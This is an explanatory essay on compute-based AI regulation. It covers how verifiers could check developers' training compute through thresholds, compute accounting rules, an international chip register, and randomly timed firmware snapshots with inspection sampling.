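# Proving compliance and checking safety: developers, verifiers and trust in compute-based AI regulation

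## The developer, the verifier and the two questions

Proposals for compute-based regulation would govern artificial intelligence through the computing power used to build it. Companies that build the most capable AI systems run thousands of specialised chips for months, and an outsider can find and count chips more easily than ideas or data. The proposals therefore attach rules to large computing jobs. The developer builds the system and supplies evidence that it followed the rules, and a separate party, the verifier, checks that evidence. The verifier might be a national regulator, a treaty body, a rival government or a private auditor.

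*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, set out one of the earliest detailed designs for compute-based AI regulation. Nayak presented it to a university class in autumn 2024 and explained the division of labour by comparing it to a building site, where a builder puts up the building and provides proof of compliance, and a safety inspector checks that the building is safe. Similarly, the developer trains the model and provides the proof, and the verifier checks that the model is "safe/compliant", as Nayak's slide put it.

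Whether a developer has complied and whether its model is safe are two different questions. A developer complies if it follows a stated rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. A model is safe if it does no unacceptable harm in the conditions in which people will use it. Inspecting a developer against a checklist tests compliance, but the people who use the model mostly care about safety.

### Evidence and certificates

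"Proof" is ambiguous here as well. It can mean the drawings, steel receipts and photographs of wiring that the builder gives the inspector, or the certificate that the inspector gives the public. Computer security has separate words for these. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document on how one machine can establish the state of another, calls the first "Evidence" and the second an "Attestation Result". In its example, a citizen takes a birth certificate to the passport agency, which checks it and issues a passport. The citizen then shows the passport to an immigration officer, who never sees the birth certificate.

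The three parties are the developer, the verifier and whoever relies on the verdict, such as a customer, a minister or a foreign government. The verifier has to trust whatever produced the evidence, which in computing often means trusting the manufacturer of the chip that recorded and signed it. The developer has to trust the verifier with secrets. Those who rely on the verdict have to trust a verifier whose work they cannot repeat. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the thing trusted. People can trust something untrustworthy; building inspectors, for example, have approved buildings they should have failed.

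### What training is, and why regulators look at chips

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the network, the developer feeds data through it, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. The finished model is essentially a file of weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

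Shavit illustrates the scale of training with figures for two models. Chinchilla took about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full use one chip would need some 6,670 days to train Chinchilla, and 19 chips would need a year. A projected model in the same family with ten trillion weights would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 412,000 such chips for a year. Nineteen chips would fit in a server rack, so monitoring could plausibly detect only the much larger runs. Rules therefore usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies.

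Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute suits a regulator better than the other ingredients of AI:

- Big clusters of chips are detectable, since they fill large buildings and draw a lot of power.
- A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models copy easily.
- Chips and operations are quantities that a regulator can measure.
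- A few firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

Ownership is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

This visibility is limited because, as Shavit points out, training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Counting chips can show that somebody could have carried out a large run, but the verifier depends on the developer's disclosures to learn which run it was. Shavit concentrates on the moment a model is created because anyone who holds the weights afterwards can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Small systems escape detection altogether, and Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that need little compute but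 have dangerous abilities among the weaknesses of compute-based regulation.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Of the evidence a verifier needs, a cloud company may know only which machines were busy, and the developer may know only what it was training. A rule therefore has to specify what evidence each company must supply.

### Where "prover" and "verifier" come from

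Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "prover" for the party that must show it kept the rules and "verifier" for the party that checks. They trace both words to theoretical computer science. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, imagined a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with very little. The prover tries to convince the verifier that a mathematical statement is true, but may be lying. This kind of proof resembles one explained in class, where the listener can interrupt with questions, rather than one written down in a book.

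One of their examples shows why questions help. It uses the remainders left after division by a large number *m*. Some of these remainders are squares, and nobody knows a fast way to tell which without the factors of *m*. The prover claims that a certain *x* is not a square. The verifier picks a random *r*, secretly flips a coin, and sends *r*² for heads or *x* times *r*² for tails. The prover must say which side came up. If *x* is not a square, *r*² is a square and *x* times *r*² is not, so a powerful prover answers correctly every time. If *x* is a square, both are random squares and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

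*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) states the two properties that such a system must have. Completeness means that a prover with a true claim will almost certainly convince the verifier. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability.

AI regulation borrows the central idea that a weak verifier can police a strong prover by asking questions the prover cannot predict. The same idea justifies inspecting a random sample of chips instead of all of them. AI regulation also borrows a goal from the second half of the 1985 paper, where Goldwasser and colleagues asked how little a proof could reveal beyond the truth of the statement. A proof that reveals nothing else, called a zero-knowledge proof, appeals to developers because they treat their weights, data and methods as trade secrets.

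The borrowed version lacks some of what made the mathematics so strong. The verifier of 1985 had to trust only its own coin flips, whereas a verifier of AI training has to trust logs, meters and chips. The mathematical claim was also exact, for example that a number is a square. "This run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations" can be made nearly that exact, but "this model is safe" cannot. A regulator also wants proof of a negative, that *no* forbidden run took place, and Shavit approaches this indirectly by having the prover account for what its chips did instead.

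### A prover that cheats only if it can look honest

Any checking scheme needs an assumption about how badly the other side might behave. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The idea comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2007 paper by Aumann and Lindell, describes a middle ground between participants who follow the protocol but snoop and participants who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought many companies, politicians and diplomats belong in this middle group because they are willing to cheat but not to face the embarrassment of being caught.

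Their guarantee is correspondingly modest. Cheating can still succeed, but the risk of being caught makes it not worth trying. A protocol has a deterrence factor ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic construction, one side prepares two copies of an encrypted computation, the other side opens one at random to check it, and both sides then use the remaining copy. A single bad copy goes undetected half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

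Whether cheating is worth the risk depends on the stakes. Suppose a prover gains *G* from cheating undetected and loses *L* if caught, and the verifier catches cheating with probability ε. The prover gains on average from cheating when (1 − ε)*G* is greater than *εL*. If ε is 0.9, the detection rate in Shavit's worked figures, *G* must be more than nine times *L*. A company facing prosecution and a ruined reputation will probably stay honest at those odds, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model might not. The formula also understates the incentive to cheat, because it assumes that a prover who is caught gains nothing. Shavit's figures allow detection up to 30 days after the run ends, when the prover already has the weights. He suggests setting the detection target at a fraction of the forbidden amount so that the verifier catches violations earlier.

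The two senses of "proof" matter again here, because detecting cheating is different from proving it to others. In the basic covert model, an honest party that notices cheating cannot persuade a third party such as a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later extension of the model, adds a certificate that the honest party can publish as evidence of the cheating. A treaty verifier would badly want something similar if it accused a government based on data nobody else could examine.

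### Regulators at home, rivals abroad

Shavit considers two kinds of oversight. In domestic oversight, a government checks companies inside its borders and can fine them, prosecute them or order them to keep records. In international oversight, other governments or an international body check compliance, and the prover may itself be a state. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent. Under them, Russia let American inspectors make random visits to its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

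The international case is much harder. A government can compel several firms to pool chips for one secret run, and it can have its intelligence services try to defeat the monitoring equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery, from cooperative ones, in which the prover helps to demonstrate its own compliance. An agreement about training needs cooperative methods because satellites can show a data centre but not the computation inside it. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state is a prover when it opens its own facilities and a verifier when it inspects the other's, so both have a reason to refuse any method they would not tolerate at home.

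### Three claims behind one certificate

A certificate that invites the public to rely on an AI model rests on three claims:

1. The training run that the developer declared is the one that took place, and the developer hid no other.
2. That run met the rule.
3. A model that meets the rule is safe.

The first two together establish compliance, but the third does not follow from them. Suppose a building code requires office floors to carry 250 kilograms per square metre. The builder's records are honest, and an inspector correctly finds that the floor meets the requirement. A tenant then fills the storey with shelves of archive paper weighing three times as much, and the floor gives way because the code's limit was meant for offices, not warehouses. A code can also miss a hazard that is not yet understood, so an inspector in 1960 could correctly pass a building lined with asbestos. Nor does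 breaking a rule always make a building unsafe, since a staircase two centimetres narrower than the code allows may never hurt anyone.

Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI. Even if a verifier proves that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a test of some risk, someone still needs to show separately that X and Y address the danger people were worried about. Shavit conceded in 2023 that training compute could not reliably predict what a model would be able to do.

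A rule can address safety directly by requiring the model to pass an evaluation, meaning a test of what it can do or tends to do. Both Shavit and Baker and colleagues provide for such rules, which narrow the gap. But the third claim then becomes "a model that passes this test is safe", and whether that is true depends on the test. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns that a prover who knows the detailed content of a test can prepare a model to pass while defying the test's purpose. Even with a good test, the first claim is still needed, because the developer could submit one model and secretly run another.

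Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals, two for the computing work the prover has reported (its declared uses) and two for unreported work. The building parallels in the last column are illustrative.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a prover might cheat | On a building site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover really did the computing it declared | Falsify the declaration | Drawings that do not match the structure |
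| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | Declare a violation openly and hope nobody notices | Accurate drawings of a floor that is too weak |
| 2.A | Known computing clusters did no large undeclared work | Run a secret job on declared chips | An extra storey on a known site |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Hide the chips | A second building that nobody reported |

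If every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses comply. Baker and colleagues apply this reasoning only to large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A rational cheat will attack whichever subgoal gives the best chance of escape, so a scheme that catches 95% of violations on three subgoals and 40% on the fourth will catch about 40% of their violations. The rate may be lower or higher if the prover spreads small violations over several subgoals, and Baker and colleagues suggest tighter limits within each subgoal to allow for this.

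Subgoals 1.A, 2.A and 2.B together make up the first claim, and 1.B is the second. Researchers tend to work on one or two subgoals and assume the others are met. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that records fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The device serves 1.A and 2.A, and the paper does not address hidden data centres or which computing jobs a rule should permit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses secret work on a monitored machine. It assumes that the declared work really ran, because a power meter alone cannot confirm that. Checking the declaration requires other tools, such as a training transcript, which is the developer's record of the run.

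None of the four subgoals covers the third claim. Baker and colleagues leave it to rule-makers, and advise them to set cautious thresholds where they cannot target the harm precisely and to revise those thresholds as they learn more.

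## Writing a rule that a verifier can check

Nobody can measure harm that has not happened yet, so rule-makers regulate something measurable that they hope tracks the danger. The measurements that a verifier can make most exactly are often the least relevant. Two people can count the operations in a training run and roughly agree, but the total does not show whether the model will help someone make nerve gas. Testing the model by requesting such help measures the danger much more directly, but the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try.

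### What each kind of rule measures

Shavit lists what a verifier could learn by monitoring a training run: the total compute, properties of the data, settings of the training method, and the finished model's test scores. A rule can use any of these to trigger a report, an approval process, a ban or an order to add safeguards.

To enforce a limit on training compute, the verifier counts operations or estimates them from the size of the model and its dataset. Compute is a proxy for general ability, since larger training runs have tended to produce models that can do more, including more harm. The limit applies equally to all large models, whatever their purpose.

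Rules on training data target particular abilities. One of Shavit's examples is whether a language model's training text contains code for exploiting security flaws. The verifier has to establish what the dataset contains and that the developer trained on nothing else. Software can search for exact copies of known files, but someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar program is an attack or a teaching exercise. Small quantities are also hard to police. Ten million words on pathogens would make up less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-word dataset. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation.

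Some rules restrict training methods because of the worry that a new method will produce a sudden gain in ability. Such a rule might cap the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Given an honest training record, the verifier can calculate that share exactly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list of approved techniques and would forbid all others in runs above a certain size. Inspectors would not have to recognise a dangerous new method, but they would have to notice when unfamiliar code was labelled as an approved technique.

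Test scores measure the danger most directly. A rule can set a ceiling on a test of dangerous ability, or a floor on a test of good behaviour such as refusing criminal requests. Even a precise score can mislead, because a model often does better with more attempts, better instructions or extra training. Shavit therefore includes tests in which the examiner trains the model further before scoring it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the main threshold for pausing development, arguing that they cannot cover every risk. Tests also come late, because developers must at least partly train a model before anyone can test it.

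Rules can combine these measures. Shavit imagines a rule that any model trained with more than X operations of reinforcement learning for writing code must not score above Y on test Z. Requiring both conditions exempts harmless models, but it also lets a developer avoid the rule by staying just under whichever threshold is easier. A rule that applies when *either* condition holds is harder to avoid but covers more harmless models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate triggers of this kind for money and compute. A developer could stay under a single threshold by trading one for the other, because machine-written training data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while human-written data is expensive but takes almost none.

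Procedural duties require a developer to take certain steps, such as testing a model before release or following a published safety plan. The verifier can confirm from dated records that a test took place before the release, but showing that the test was any good is much harder. These duties guard against carelessness, but a developer can comply by following a plan that promises very little. Baker and colleagues translate some of these duties into facts about models and data. A duty to keep testing becomes a requirement that the model be tested at fixed intervals of training compute, and a duty to halt work on a risky model becomes a requirement that no stronger model descend from it and that it produce no new output.

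### Counting the compute of one model

Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, also called parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for the EU's AI Act, gives a formula for models of this type:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Running the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. For Llama 3 405B, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times a threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of a threshold of 10²⁶. The formula assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, so the count has to be adjusted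 for the many newer models that use only some of them.

The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 H100 chips running for 69 days at 40% of top speed would also perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the true fraction were 50%, the total would be 4.7 × 10²⁵. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and comparing the geometric mean with the threshold. The Commission lets developers choose a method and allows an error of 30%. For Llama 3 405B, that gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10²⁵,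 which crosses neither threshold.

What the developer includes in the count can matter much more. The table below shows some of these choices. The fine-tuning figure is Erben and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3 405B, and the other cases are hypothetical variations on it.

| Item | Case | Total without it (FLOP) | Total with it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on example answers, 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 3.83 × 10²⁵ |
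| Heavy reinforcement learning | Takes a fifth of the whole training budget | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 4.74 × 10²⁵ |
| Rejected synthetic data | A model of the same size writes 10 trillion tokens; the developer keeps 1 trillion | 3.87 × 10²⁵ | 4.60 × 10²⁵ |
| Failed runs | The developer abandons two other full-size runs | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 1.14 × 10²⁶ |
| Teacher model | An 8-billion-weight model learns from 1 trillion tokens written by the 405-billion-weight model | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3.88 × 10²⁵ |

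The last row shows distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher". Counting the teacher's training raises the student's total 45-fold, from far below the lower threshold to well above it. Counting failed runs puts the original model above the higher threshold.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate rejected synthetic data, because finding the best ten samples required producing a hundred. It excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, so the developer in the table's example could remove about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the total by publishing all ten trillion tokens. It also excludes teachers and failed experiments, the latter because it reasons that they improve the final model only through what people learn from them.

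Casper and colleagues would count both, because a developer could otherwise move most of a project into whatever category is exempt. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but that figure did not include training the more powerful model that served as a teacher. Casper and colleagues would exempt free, open resources made by others, whose history may be impossible to trace. To stop developers from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer published in the previous six months or so. They would also exempt work done purely to reduce risk, because counting it would give a company near the threshold a reason to skip safety training. The developer would have to justify each of these exemptions in an itemised report.

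Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, to show why the second condition is necessary. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only weight updates would miss more than 99% of the computation.

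A rule-maker could simply decide most of these questions, and a strict definition would make the compute count reasonably checkable. Counting the whole project, as Casper and colleagues want, makes evasion harder, but the verifier then needs records of every abandoned experiment as well as the run that produced the model.

### Why compute tracks danger imperfectly

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and the models that developers can train below the threshold must remain harmless. The second condition has been weakening.

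Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that more efficient algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind most language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own.

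Training has also changed. Developers used to spend nearly all their compute on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and total compute was a fair guide to what the model could do. About 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, went to later training, and Erben and colleagues judge that this improved its reasoning out of proportion to the compute used. They add that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the shift. Newer techniques may need much less compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a method called on-policy self-distillation matches the reasoning ability gained from reinforcement learning while using 10 to 100 times less compute, by giving the model feedback on each token of an answer instead of one reward at the end.

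Some of a model's ability now comes from compute spent when people use it. The model can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that works longer on each answer. None of the legal thresholds it reviews imposes any duty based on this later compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used in training and in use. That would track ability better but would be harder to check in advance, because the user can still decide how long the model works after the verifier has finished checking.

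Some dangers depend little on a model's general ability. ESM3, a biology model that works with proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that regulators should treat it as a systemic risk anyway, using their power to designate models below the threshold.

In a 2024 critique quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called the link between compute and risk highly uncertain and fast-changing, and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Later evidence bears out the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on what a threshold is for. Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation has weakened but still consider compute the best measure available before a model is in use. Developers have tended to spend efficiency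 savings on larger runs, so the most advanced models have continued to need a great deal of compute, even as the compute needed to match the previous year's abilities has fallen.

Better verification would not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that confirming compliance with a technical rule leaves open whether the rule serves its purpose. They call writing good rules an important unsolved problem and leave it outside their study. Shavit thinks thresholds should be based on the abilities a model would have, which rule-makers would first have to learn to predict.

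### Compute as a trigger for scrutiny

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes using compute only as a filter to select models for closer examination. Erben and colleagues agree, and would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. They aim to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models, few enough for a regulator's staff to examine.

The best argument for this approach is that its mistakes have limited consequences. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to run some tests and file some reports. If it misses a dangerous one, the regulator can still designate that model by other means, as with ESM3. Compute is also known before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins, a developer can be fairly sure that it will cross the threshold. Small companies and universities mostly fall below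 the threshold because they cannot afford such runs.

Deciding how the threshold should move is difficult. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continued while the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that only just qualified one year could be matched the next by one 12 to 15 times below the new threshold. The filter would keep catching the largest new models but miss smaller ones with last year's dangerous abilities. Supporters can reply that regulators would have had a year to study those abilities and prepare defences. That seems reasonable for abilities society can adapt to in a year, but not for help with biological weapons. The filter's usefulness also depends on the examination that follows it.

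### A cap because nobody can check safety

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, want an international ban on large training runs. They fear that companies will build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, sets these limits:

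- It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must disclose all its code and data beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs below 10²² need no approval.
- Further training of existing models may not exceed 10²³.

A separate limit on unmonitored hardware supports these numbers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 of those chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft also allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

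Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. To enforce a compute cap, a verifier only has to check whether a number is above or below a line. Scher and colleagues argue that if there is even a 10% chance of human extinction, setting the line too low would do far less harm than setting it too high. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for using a number to avoid arguments over words.

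A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be very restrictive. Llama 3 405B used about 38 times that much compute, and its release in 2024 did not cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that the cap needs a margin because better algorithms will make future models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable than today's. But algorithmic progress is also the proposal's weak point. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years will be equivalent to one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

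The cap on further training has the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the fifth used after pretraining was about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit. If self-distillation could achieve the same result with a hundredth of the compute, it would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and would need no approval.

For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. It would enforce the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The simple number therefore works only if governments can also police what researchers are thinking about, which is among the hardest things to verify.

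### Rules for the company instead of the model

A third approach is to regulate the developer or its practices. Erben and colleagues explain that regulating models is difficult because developers constantly update them, merge them and train them on one another's output, until nobody can say where one model ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or whole families of models, because two versions that differ by a little fine-tuning often behave alike.

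A company is a much more stable target for a rule. It remains responsible when it changes its training method, splits a project into smaller runs or uses more compute on each answer, all of which can undermine a rule based on counting training operations. It also makes decisions that a model's properties don't reflect, such as whether to delay a release after a worrying test.

The EU's code of practice for developers of advanced models already contains duties of this kind. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department, analyses one of them. A company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

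An auditor can confirm that a named person holds each post and has a budget. It is much harder to establish whether that person could stop a profitable release, and a healthy culture has no unit of measurement. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds a similar gap in the code's wider requirements, which prescribe what a safety framework must contain but give too little guidance on making it work. Chip monitoring would not help much with this. Baker and colleagues say their methods may not cover rules on company ownership or general cybersecurity, though they expect whistleblowers to be good at revealing whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work.

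## Accounting for the chips

A developer can give a verifier honest records of ten training runs and still hide an eleventh. The only general way to rule out a hidden run is to account for the chips that could have carried it out. A developer might hide a large run on chips the verifier already knows about, or on chips nobody has reported. For unreported chips, Shavit proposes an international register of chip owners. For known chips, he combines automatic records kept by each chip with spot checks by inspectors.

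### A register that starts at the factory

The register starts at the factory because few factories can make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size used for efficient AI training. In 2023, there were fewer than two dozen such plants worldwide. Cameras on key machines could monitor each plant's output, and governments could learn of new plants by tracking sales of the lithography equipment that prints the circuits.

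The plants send finished wafers to other firms, which cut them up and package them as chips. These firms are more numerous and harder to monitor, so Shavit wants a chain of custody in which whoever last held a missing batch is held responsible for it. When a chip reaches its buyer, the register links its serial number to the new owner, who must then report any resale or damage. Investigators check any owner's report that a large number of chips have been destroyed. A consortium of governments would run the register on behalf of all verifiers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its member states.

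Chips are easier to account for because the five cloud companies in Epoch AI's ownership figures hold most of the world's AI compute, and companies of that kind already track their equipment. Chips sold before the register exists are a bigger problem. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to find. He expected them to matter less as faster chips replaced them, but every year without a register adds to the number that someone would later have to trace.

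### Snapshots at random moments

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights and updates it after every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupt training at random moments and copy that piece to storage that the developer controls, so the weights stay with the developer. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce. It would then either keep the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts.

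An inspector who later reads the hash can demand the matching weights and the training transcript that explains how they were produced. (Checking that transcript is a separate problem.) The random timing prevents the developer from preparing for a snapshot. Snapshots slow training because the other chips in the run may have to wait while one copies its memory. Shavit therefore assumes that each chip takes only one snapshot every ten days on average.

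Signed reports sent over a network might be enough to deter most developers. A government with unlimited access to its own chips could probably defeat their security features, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage. Shavit therefore adds inspections. The inspector either visits the data centre or examines the chip at a neutral site, after the owner has removed any sensitive storage. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Confirming the serial number also shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. As in a financial audit, refusing to cooperate counts as evidence of guilt.

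### How many chips to inspect

A single chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so inspectors need only a random sample. Shavit's formula for the size of the sample is easier to read in two parts:

q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

s ≥ (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it. The other symbols are:

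- s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- Tₘ, the length of the monitoring period in days
- T, the length of the training run in days
- p, the desired probability of catching the run
- H, the size of the run in FLOP
- a, the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- C, the number of chips the developer owns
- f, the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- e, the mathematical constant 2.718

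Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips and uses some of them for a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP lasting 30 days. An H100 can perform about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs 3,819 chips, or 3.8% of the developer's stock. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip averages three in 30 days. The chance that it records none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so about 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one. The share of the developer's chips that hold a snapshot from the run, q, is therefore 3.8% × 95%, or about 3.6%.

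If inspectors examine s chips, the chance that none of them shows evidence of the run is 0.964 to the power s. That chance falls to 10% at about 62 chips, so inspecting 62 chips a month, or about 760 a year, gives a 90% chance of catching the run.

Shavit's own table gives 771 a year because it assumes the run lasts a year. A year-long run needs only 314 chips, which are harder to find in any one month, but inspectors get twelve chances. The two effects nearly cancel, so the developer gains almost nothing by training more slowly.

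The number of inspections rises roughly in proportion to the stock of chips and falls in proportion to the size of the run. The table below gives Shavit's figures for inspections per year. A dash means the stock is too small to complete the run in a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
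| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

Some of the assumptions favour the developer. Shavit supposes that chips train at full speed, which almost never happens. At 40% of full speed, the 30-day run would need 9,550 chips, and 24 inspections a month would be enough. But if chips recorded one snapshot every hundred days instead of every ten, inspectors would have to examine about 230 chips a month.

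If the legal limit is H operations, a snapshot from the first H operations of a training run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least 2H. To catch smaller violations, the verifier can halve H in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

### How many inspectors the world would need

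Several developers could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, either on their own initiative or under a government's direction. Inspectors who audited only one developer would then see a much smaller share of the chips involved. Shavit proposes treating the whole world as a single chip owner. He assumed a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

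Shavit's assumed stock equals 30 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. With 20 million, his method gives about 154 inspectors. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that compute capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the total to roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which leads to nearly the same total. With 50 million H100-equivalents, catching the same run would take about 386 inspectors, and if growth continued, about 1,000 a year later.

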